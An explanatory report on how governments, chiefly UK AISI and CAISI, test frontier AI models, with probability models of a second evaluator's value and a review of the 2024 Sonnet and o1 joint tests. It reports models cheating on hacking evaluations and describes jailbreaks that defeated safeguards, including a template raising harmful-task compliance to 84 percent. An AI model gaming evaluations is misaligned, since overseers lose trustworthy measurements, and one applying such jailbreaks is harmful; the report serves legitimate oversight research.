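# Safety Testing of Frontier AI by Several Governments Compared with One National Institute

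## Which governments test frontier AI models, and how?

Several governments run institutes that test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Testers look for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as hacking or knowledge useful for biological weapons. They also test the safeguards that developers build around those abilities, and check whether models act unsafely when working on their own. Britain and the United States created the first two institutes around the time of a summit on AI safety in November 2023. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one, which has changed its name twice, is best known as CAISI.

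Most frontier models come from American companies, which makes the United States the host state, the country where the developers are based and whose law governs them. A British or Korean test of an American model therefore repeats, at least in part, work that the US government has done or could do. The case for repeating it depends on what the second test reveals.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards switched off. For example, UK AISI received an OpenAI model before its release and tested it on a 32-stage attack on a simulated corporate network. Human experts would need about 20 hours for the attack. The model completed it in two of ten attempts, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), a Korean newspaper report. This result doesn't show whether an ordinary customer could get the same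 help from the released product.

In a safeguard evaluation, testers leave a model's protections on and try to get forbidden help anyway. They most want to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that makes the model answer nearly all forbidden requests in a domain. In February 2026, UK AISI presented Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model can raise concern on a capability test but not on a safeguard evaluation, or the reverse, because a developer may put strong protections on a very capable model or weak ones on a mediocre one.

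Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing time. When UK AISI and the security company Irregular let the same models use more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) on hacking tasks, success rates rose. Two institutes can therefore report different results for the same model because one put more effort into elicitation. A finding that a model cannot do something is also less reliable when testers put less effort into elicitation.

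### The British and American institutes

UK AISI grew out of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and opened as the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024 it had begun pre-deployment testing, which means testing models before their public release, with access granted by the developers. It took its present name in February 2025, along with what its director, Beaumont (2025), called a "clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review*. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models.

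The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told staff and advisers that CAISI's new task was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

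The second change came in the autumn of 2026, when the official name became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to NIST's page of that title. The change very probably follows from an order that President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST still lists recent work under the older abbreviation, CAISI, which remains the handier name.

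CAISI's official tasks go well beyond safety. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition, and represents American interests against what NIST calls burdensome regulation by foreign governments. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent head.

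In April 2024 the two institutes signed an agreement to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, as UK AISI announced at the time. They jointly tested two models before release that year, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The cooperation continued through changes in both governments' policies and the American institute's first change of name, and in July 2026 the institutes published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

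### The other members of the International Network

Britain and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Its founding text, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), set out the aim of common technical approaches to research, testing and guidance. According to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025. The group is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it.

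The Network works mainly on methods. Its members have run joint testing exercises, and in July 2026 they completed their first guidance document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's topics, which include choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and improving elicitation step by step.

Membership does not bring access to unreleased models. Britain and the United States have both tested them many times. South Korea's institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, more than UK AISI had reported eight months earlier. But all 42 were already on the market, and the country had no legal or institutional channel for receiving models before release.

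The evidence for the remaining members is thinner. South Korea's science ministry told Money Today that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had no cases of testing. But the ministry seems to have counted only evaluations of commercial models that governments had published, and it credited Britain with just two, both joint projects with the United States. UK AISI has published several more on its blog, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The ministry's count therefore doesn't show what these governments have tested in private, and it omits Kenya. Britain and the United States are the only members with an established record of testing before release, so the second government testing a model has so far nearly always been Britain's.

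### A pre-deployment test, step by step

A test starts when a developer decides to share an unreleased model. The testers may get an unfinished version. In November 2025, for example, UK AISI described tests of a "pre‑release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For tests of dangerous abilities, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The tested model can therefore differ from the one customers later use, because training may continue and developers restore the safeguards.

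An American executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review window, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). At a White House meeting with developers on 4 August, participants discussed a plan for government access for up to 30 days before the release of closed models that pose significant risks to national security. They also discussed exempting open-weight models, whose developers publish the model itself for anyone to run. British access, including how long it lasts, depends on the developer's goodwill.

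During the window, testers run each task repeatedly because a few attempts can understate what a model can do. On the simulated network, for example, if a model succeeds in one attempt out of five, a tester who tries it only twice will see two failures 64 percent of the time and may conclude that the attack is beyond it. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing only failures falls to about 11 percent. Testers also have to read the records of what the model did, because a score can overstate its ability too. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In the United States, specialists from other agencies can join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings.

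The results go privately to the developer, who decides what to do about them. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI cannot require them. Private reports can still lead to fixes. In 2025, UK AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on attempts to get help with biological weapons from models with safeguards. The work exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and Beaumont counts these among the flaws his institute helped to fix. Testing may also continue after a model's release, because CAISI's agreements cover post-release assessment.

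The last step is publishing the results, which does not always happen. UK AISI posts summaries of many of its tests. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, and then stopped publishing its reports. Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. There are good reasons to withhold some information. In a paper for the Network, Canada's institute argues for the greatest possible openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold hazardous data and the details of jailbreaks. When a report is not published, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason is this kind of discretion, a lack of findings or a political decision.

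### What a government can demand

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only new legislation could give it one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Instead, the government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere, a research partnership with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a collaboration with Microsoft that covers evaluating dangerous abilities and testing safeguards.

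*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI in September 2026, despite these arrangements. The arrangements also do not bind the host state, which that same month asked developers to keep new models from the British testers, then withdrew the request after 17 days. Other institutes have noticed that they depend on the host state. After the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model, delegates at a meeting in Seoul in July asked for earlier information from Washington before it took such steps again, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026).

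Testing in the United States is also voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Meta still had not signed in late June, when the White House was pressing it to do so, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

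The order of 2 June also called for a framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had finished the framework by early August and that taking part is voluntary. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still secret more than a month after its completion. CAISI had no law of its own in June, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

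Formally, a developer may refuse either government. In practice, refusing the US government probably has worse consequences for an American company, because that government can regulate it, buy from it and restrict its exports.

### Finding, confirming and disclosing

Suppose UK AISI announces that a new American model can break into a company's network unaided. The second government has added to the known risks only if neither the developer nor CAISI had already seen the model do this, and nobody would have known before release without the British test.

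UK AISI might instead have used its own tasks and elicitation to confirm a capability the developer had already observed. Such a confirmation reveals no new danger, but it gives those who must act on the result better grounds for believing it, which is useful because scores depend so heavily on effort and the number of attempts. It is less useful if the second team borrowed the first team's tasks and tools, because it would then repeat any mistakes built into them.

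Or the British report might have been the first public disclosure of an ability that CAISI had already found and reported only to the developer. Such a disclosure could matter a great deal to other governments and to companies that have to defend their networks, but it would not show whether British testers are better at detecting risks.

One report can be several of these at once, such as new to CAISI but already known to the developer. The public record makes them hard to tell apart because CAISI has stopped publishing, so almost any British result will look like a discovery to someone who reads only the published reports. Counting it as a discovery requires some evidence of what the others knew, such as a developer's statement that the flaw was new to it or a dated account from both institutes. A fix that follows a British report suggests that the developer either did not know of the flaw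 or had not acted on it. It is much weaker evidence about what CAISI knew, since CAISI may have sent the developer the same warning a week earlier.

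## When does a second evaluator find what the first missed?

How much a second evaluator adds depends on how often each one finds a flaw and on whether the two tend to miss the same flaws. Software reliability researchers worked out most of the mathematics to learn how much safer it is to use two teams of programmers or inspectors than one. Their results explain when a second test should help, but they did not study government institutes, so estimating how much it helps in AI testing requires evidence about the institutes themselves.

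### The gain from a second test

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw. The first evaluator finds it with chance p1 and the second with chance p2. If they miss independently, the first one's failure tells us nothing about whether the second will fail too, and the chance that both miss is simply (1 − p1)(1 − p2). The chance that at least one finds the flaw is then

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

Suppose the first evaluator finds a flaw with probability p1 = 0.6 and the second with probability p2 = 0.5. If their misses are independent, both miss the flaw 20 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.5), so together they find it 80 percent of the time. That is 20 percentage points more than the first evaluator alone, and this added chance of finding a real risk is the second evaluator's marginal detection value.

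Misses are often correlated, though. With a correlation r between them, the chance that both evaluators miss becomes

(1 − p1)(1 − p2) + r·√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

The added term is the covariance, which measures how much the two evaluators tend to miss the same flaws. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) derives the same sum of a product and a covariance for a nuclear plant with two protection programs, either of which can shut down the reactor. The plant is in danger only if both programs fail, just as a flaw stays hidden only if both evaluators miss it.

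In the example, the square root is about 0.245. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds about 12 points to the chance that both miss, which cuts the second evaluator's contribution from 20 points to about 8.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | At least one finds the flaw | Gain from the second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8% | 92% | 32 points |
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 32% | 68% | 8 points |
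| 0.82 | 40% | 60% | none |

A correlation of 0.82 is the highest possible with these detection rates. At that level, the second evaluator still finds half of all flaws, but the first also finds every one of those, so a second institute can be competent and still add nothing.

The opposite happens when the first evaluator never tests for a risk. Then p1 = 0, the square root is zero, and the gain equals p2. A second evaluator who finds such a flaw half of the time adds 50 points. Even one who finds it only 20 percent of the time adds 20 points, as much as the better evaluator added in the first example with no correlation.

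A few such gaps can account for much of the benefit. Suppose the first evaluator never tests for 10 out of 100 flaws. The second evaluator finds five of those 10 and, with a correlation of 0.5, adds about seven discoveries among the other 90. The neglected tenth of the flaws thus supplies about two-fifths of the gain. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a second government should look first at what the first leaves out, if it has the skill to test for it.

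### Why evaluators miss the same flaws

Correlated misses are risks that several evaluators all overlook. They can occur even when the evaluators have no contact, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analyzed this question for computer programs. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee defined the difficulty of each possible input as the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. They proved that two separately written programs will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally difficult. The excess equals the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs.

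They illustrated the idea with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time, and under another, 60 percent. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half of the time. If the results were independent, both would land tails 25 percent of the time. They actually do so 26 percent of the time because both coins are tossed under the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

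The effect is no longer small when flaws differ more in difficulty. Suppose half of a model's flaws are easy and half are hard, and each evaluator misses 10 percent of the easy ones and 90 percent of the hard ones. Each evaluator then misses half of the flaws overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 25 percent of flaws. Instead, both miss the same 41 percent, the average of 0.1² and 0.9², so their misses have a correlation of 0.64.

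In this example, the correlation is zero among the easy flaws alone and among the hard flaws alone. The value of r for two institutes therefore depends on which flaws one counts. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) similarly argues that how correlated AI models' answers seem depends on what the researcher takes independence to look like, and on which models and questions the comparison includes.

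Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs engineers would need to get the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion. For one plausible but hypothetical spread of difficulty, the answer was 17, compared with five if the programs failed independently. Those numbers don't carry over to AI testing, where one evaluator's warning may be enough without a majority.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) offers the theory closest to AI testing, applying the same reasoning to the search for faults in one program. Using the same method twice finds fewer faults than it would if the two searches were independent, again unless all faults are equally hard to find. A fault that the first search misses is probably hard for that method to find, so the second search will probably miss it too.

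*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on this question. At the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, 27 students each worked from the same specification to write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random test cases, drawn separately for each student so that a common test would not remove the same faults from every program. Then they ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

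Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together in only about 127 cases.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round their numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not think the specification had caused the shared faults.

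In the first analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, so working in different places did not keep the students from making the same mistakes. Testers working for different governments may also share mistakes.

The programmers in the experiment were students, their programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and they all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. The experiment also led to a public dispute with supporters of the method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused those supporters of making inaccurate statements about their work.

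The experiment also showed that duplication can help. Littlewood and colleagues point out in their 2001 review that, in the same data, groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average gain did not guarantee that any particular group would be more reliable.

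In AI testing, evaluators' errors can also be correlated because they share testing software or use language models to grade the answers of the model under test. Two institutes might choose graders from different companies and still overlook the same dangerous answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

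*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Forecasting is a different task from grading, so these values are not suitable for the formula for two institutes. But they show that using a grader from another company is a weak protection against shared mistakes.

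### How different methods help

Correlation falls when the flaws that are hard for one evaluator are easier for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the excess of joint failures is the covariance between the two patterns. Unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model, this covariance can be negative, so two different methods can, in theory, fail together less often than independence predicts.

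For example, suppose half of a model's flaws appear in short conversations and half appear only when the model works alone for hours. One evaluator specialises in conversations and misses 10 percent of the conversation flaws and 90 percent of the long-task flaws. A second evaluator specialises in long tasks and has the opposite record. Each still misses half of the flaws overall, as in the earlier example. But together they miss only 9 percent of each kind, so they find 91 percent of all the flaws. Two evaluators with the same speciality would find 59 percent.

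It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one from an experiment with planted errors. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues called the second case rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real software project. In their paper on fault detection, Littlewood and colleagues were more hopeful about searching for faults than about writing programs. Testers can choose methods that target different faults and can more easily measure how far the methods overlap.

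If two methods are equally good on average but find different things difficult, combining them should beat using one of them twice, even without a negative correlation between them. The same logic applies to larger groups, so with five evaluators and three equally good methods, it is better to divide the evaluators two, two and one than three, one and one.

The quality of the second method still matters, however, because a different but weak method can find fewer new flaws than repeating the first one. Suppose the first evaluator finds 60 percent of flaws. A second evaluator who uses the same method equally well, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, adds 12 percentage points. One who uses an independent method that finds only 20 percent of flaws adds 8. Governments that want to benefit from different methods therefore need to know roughly what the other institute tests and how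 well, and then choose methods that are both different and good.

Counting flaws can also mislead, because one method may find many that rarely do harm while another finds a single flaw that matters more than all of them. Littlewood and colleagues therefore calculated the effect on a program's reliability separately from the number of faults found, and the same rules about repeating a method or using different ones applied to both. In AI testing, one universal jailbreak for biological weapons could easily matter more than a long list of minor weaknesses.

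### Why each further evaluator adds less

The developer has usually tested a model before any government does, so the second government to test it is often the third evaluator. For example, CAISI may have already tested a model when UK AISI evaluates it.

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, studied how discoveries accumulate as more people look. They used data on 11 computer systems with design problems that made them hard to use. In five cases researchers watched people try the system, and in six cases evaluators inspected it. A simple curve fitted the results well:

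Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)^i)

Here N is the total number of problems, i is the number of users or evaluators, and λ is the chance that one of them reveals an average problem. The mean λ was 0.31. At that rate the first evaluator finds 31 percent of the problems, and the next four add 21, 15, 10 and 7 percentage points, for a total of about 84 percent.

The rate ranged from 0.12 for a large set of office programs to 0.58 for a telephone banking service whose evaluators were experts in both usability and that kind of system. When λ is low, each evaluator finds less, but each additional evaluator adds nearly as much as the one before. This could well apply to frontier models, which people can use in far more ways than a telephone banking service, but nobody has measured λ for government institutes. An institute is also a whole team with its own tools and weeks to work, so the percentages for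 individual inspectors don't transfer directly.

Nielsen and Landauer's curve assumes that people find problems independently. They noticed that single evaluators found slightly more than the fitted curve implied, which a small positive correlation would explain. This hardly mattered for usability problems, but it matters much more when difficulty varies widely. In the earlier example of easy and hard flaws, each evaluator finds half of them, so the curve predicts that five evaluators will find 97 percent. They actually find about 70 percent, which includes practically all of the easy flaws but only 41 percent of the hard ones.

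Whether a small gain justifies another evaluator depends on how much a discovery is worth. For a medium-large software project, Nielsen and Landauer assumed that finding a problem saved $15,000 and that each additional evaluator cost $600. Under these assumptions, up to 16 evaluators were worth their cost, although the ratio of benefits to costs was highest with about four. By the same reasoning, another evaluator with only a small chance of finding something new can still be worth paying for if a missed flaw could do great harm.

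### Estimating what both evaluators missed

With two lists of flaws, evaluators can also estimate how many flaws are on neither list. The method comes from biologists, who use it to estimate the number of animals in a forest. They catch some animals, mark them and release them. Later they catch a second group and count how many are marked. If most are, the population is probably small.

Suppose one institute finds 10 flaws in a model, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second institute found 4 of the first one's 10, or 40 percent. If it found 40 percent of all the flaws, its 8 are 40 percent of a total of 20. The institutes have found 14 different flaws between them, so about 6 remain. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, which here is 10 × 8 / 4.

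The estimate is rough with such small numbers. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, used simulations of software inspections to find which of six versions of the method best helps a company decide whether to inspect a document again. Chapman's formula did best. It allows for inspectors of different ability, and it corrects a bias in small samples by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result. In the example it gives about 19 flaws in all, so about 5 remain. It also gives an answer when two lists have nothing in common, where the simple formula would divide by zero.

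The estimate is too low when both institutes tend to miss the same flaws. A larger overlap lowers the estimate of how many flaws remain, but the overlap may be large only because both institutes found the same easy flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws, half easy and half hard, with the same detection rates as before. Each institute finds about 50, and about 41 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 61. The institutes have found 59 different flaws, so the estimate implies that 2 remain, when the true number is 41. Flaws that neither institute could ever find are on neither list, so the estimate would be the same however many of them there were.

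Real inspections show the same tendency. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) applied several versions of the method to inspections of software requirements and compared the estimates with the actual number of defects. The estimates were generally too low. The recommended version allows some defects to be harder to find than others. With fewer than four inspectors, the estimates were rather inaccurate, which is discouraging for two governments because they would have only two lists.

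Deliberately different methods cause the opposite error, an overestimate. In the example of the two specialists, each finds 50 of 100 flaws but only 9 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 278. A small overlap may therefore mean that many flaws remain, or only that the institutes searched in different places.

Both institutes must also have tested the same version of the model. If the developer fixes the flaws the first institute found before the second begins, the overlap disappears and the estimate becomes far too high. Testers also have to decide when two discoveries are the same flaw, which is harder for jailbreaks than for marked animals because two differently worded attacks may exploit one weakness. Comparing lists would still be useful to the two governments. They would learn from a large overlap that their methods may be too alike, although it would not prove that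 the model is safe.

### False alarms

Two evaluators are also more likely than one to report a danger that isn't there, for example when a model has cheated on a task. If each evaluator independently raises a false alarm in 5 percent of cases, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given case is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent.

This can be a serious problem when real dangers are rare. Suppose two institutes check a model for 100 possible dangers, of which 10 are real. The first institute, which detects 60 percent of real dangers, finds 6 and raises 4.5 false alarms on average. The second, which detects 50 percent, finds 2 of the 4 that the first missed and adds more than 4 false alarms, bringing the totals to 8 real dangers and almost 9 false alarms. The developer may have to delay a release while it works out which of the new warnings are real.

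It is better for governments to treat one institute's alarm as a reason for more tests, and to give it more weight once the other institute has confirmed it, than to act only when both raise the same alarm. In this example, the danger is real about 41 percent of the time when only the first institute raises an alarm, and 93 percent of the time when both do. Acting only on shared alarms would nearly eliminate false ones, since the institutes would agree on average on 3 real dangers and only 0.2 false ones, but governments would then ignore 7 of the 10 real dangers.

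That confirmation is much weaker evidence if the institutes share flawed tasks, because their false alarms are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, both would raise a false alarm in 2.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.25 percent if their false alarms were independent.

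## What did the joint American and British tests find?

UK AISI and CAISI have published three joint evaluations of AI models. In late 2024 they tested two American models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days after its release. None of the three evaluations clearly shows one institute finding a danger that the other had missed. In 2024 the institutes mostly ran different tests on the same model and published the results side by side. They did nearly the same work only when they tried to break Sonnet's safeguards, and their findings agreed.

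Later models have long since overtaken Sonnet and o1, so the 2024 scores are out of date. They still show how two institutes testing the same model in the same weeks reached different assessments of it.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Before the release, CAISI (then called US AISI) and UK AISI had access to the model for a limited period and gave Anthropic their first findings. They published their results four weeks after the release. In their summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they called their tests "separate but complementary". The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards.

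For comparison, the institutes also tested the previous Sonnet, from June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, though not every test included all three. In many of the tests, the models worked as agents. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and a record of its steps so far, ran the command the model chose, and repeated this until the model finished or used up its allowance.

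The institutes divided the work in much the same way for Sonnet and for o1:

| Domain | American test | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 public multiple-choice questions | Results not published |
| Hacking | 40 public challenges | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | 9 public machine-learning tasks | 14 families of tasks, some of them public |
| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | 4 jailbreaks, public harmful requests | 4 attacks, public and private harmful requests |

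Both institutes tested biology, but only CAISI published its results. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical laboratory research, and compared the models with PhD-level biologists. Sonnet did worse than the biologists on planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading figures. It did about as well as they did on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. CAISI noted that these questions cover research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. If UK AISI tested that knowledge, it did not publish the findings.

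In the hacking tests, the models had to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. UK AISI took 15 of its challenges from a public competition and had experts write the other 32. Reviewers graded each one by the skill it required. Given ten attempts at each challenge, Sonnet solved 90 percent of the 29 that needed some technical background but no security training, and the previous Sonnet solved 82 percent. On the 14 at "apprentice" level, which requires one to three years in the field, Sonnet solved 36 percent and its predecessor 29 percent. CAISI used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. Sonnet solved 32.5 percent within ten attempts, and the best comparison model solved 35 percent.

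Sonnet came out ahead by one challenge at the British apprentice level, five to four, and behind by one in the American test, 13 to 14. The institutes reported their averages with a standard error, which mainly reflects how a score might change with a different selection of tasks. For the British apprentice score, it is about 13 percentage points. CAISI wrote that the difference in its own test was smaller than measurement error.

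UK AISI also learned things that CAISI could not learn from its automated test. UK AISI staff helped Sonnet with challenges it had failed, to find out how much a human partner would have to contribute. On one hard challenge, Sonnet repeatedly found two of three weaknesses, but even with hints it could not exploit the cryptographic flaw at the core of the task. On another, it made a correct plan but failed to carry it out. UK AISI also compared Sonnet's results on public and private challenges, because a model may have seen solutions to the public ones in training. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private ones, although the comparison was very uncertain. CAISI used only public challenges, so it could not make this comparison.

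For software and AI development, CAISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning model. A score of 0 means no improvement and 100 means matching the best human result. Sonnet averaged 57 (standard error 7), and the previous Sonnet averaged 46 (standard error 5). The summary of results gives 48 for the best comparison model, but the detailed table has 46. CAISI did not consider the improvement statistically significant. UK AISI used tasks that would take a human expert from a few minutes to 20 hours. Sonnet succeeded in 66 percent of attempts at software engineering tasks, compared with 64 percent for its predecessor. It succeeded in 47 percent of attempts at general reasoning tasks, compared with 35 percent for GPT-4o. UK AISI acknowledged problems with its data, including technical failures that it may have counted as failures by the model.

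The two institutes' tests overlapped most on safeguards. Both took harmful requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, a public collection: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities. Both also used a jailbreak that UK AISI had written for the previous Sonnet, based on a publicly known technique.

UK AISI and CAISI graded the answers differently. UK AISI had a language model judge whether each answer complied with the request, and its staff checked samples by hand. The shared jailbreak got compliant answers to 78 percent of the HarmBench requests on a single attempt and to 98 percent within five attempts. CAISI's grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98 percent of answers scored 1. With each of the four jailbreaks CAISI tried, at least half scored 4 or 5.

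CAISI's grader was itself a version of the new Sonnet that Anthropic had set up not to refuse requests. This was a questionable choice, because models used as graders tend to accept mistakes that they would make themselves. CAISI compared the grader's scores with scores that staff had given by hand to 50 answers. The two matched exactly on 32 answers and were within one point on 47. That is close enough to support the broad conclusion that Sonnet's safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. UK AISI reached the same conclusion with a different grader.

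UK AISI also tested Sonnet as an agent with access to tools. A simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13 to 84 percent. In the British tests, one public jailbreak worked better on the new Sonnet than on the old one and another worked worse, so a tester who tried only one could have concluded that the safeguards had weakened or improved, depending on which one they tried.

US AISI and UK AISI described the limits of their tests in their technical report. The results do not indicate whether the model was safe to release. The institutes had little time, and they expected users to find better techniques and more thorough ways around the safeguards. They had tuned their agents for the two Sonnets, which could put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. They had also spent much less on each task than a human would cost, so the results could understate what every model could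 do.

### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their joint report two weeks later. The report covers biology, hacking and software development, but not safeguards. The institutes tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. This version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so both institutes adapted their agents to help it recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests.

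The hacking results for o1 differ more than those for Sonnet. In the American test, o1 solved 45 percent of the Cybench challenges within ten attempts, with a standard error of 8 points, while the best of the other models solved 35 percent. o1 solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three that none of them had.

In the British test, o1 was no better than Sonnet and perhaps worse. It solved 79 percent of the easiest challenges, against Sonnet's 90 percent. At apprentice level, the report gives inconsistent scores for o1, with 46 percent in the summary, equal to Sonnet's, and 36 percent in the detailed results. In finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, o1 solved no challenge that the other models had not.

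Both results can be right. All three of the challenges that only o1 solved in the American test were cryptography puzzles, which make up 15 of the 40 challenges in Cybench. UK AISI sorts its challenges by nine skills, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and operating on networks. Cryptography is not one of the nine, although some of the challenges involve it. Most likely, o1 was unusually good at one kind of problem that is common in the American set. Someone who saw only the American results would have thought o1 was the best model at hacking at the time, but nothing in the British results made it stand out. This is the best example in the 2024 reports of a second institute's tests adding something, because they gave a more accurate picture of an ability that the first institute had already measured.

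Each institute also contributed something the other did not. Specialists from the National Security Agency and America's civilian cybersecurity agency read the records of the American runs and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and where the models were strong. UK AISI had found in extra tests that o1-preview could warn a user when a hacking technique might set off security alerts and advise on how to avoid them, which no score in either institute's automated tests would have revealed. It thought o1 could probably do the same.

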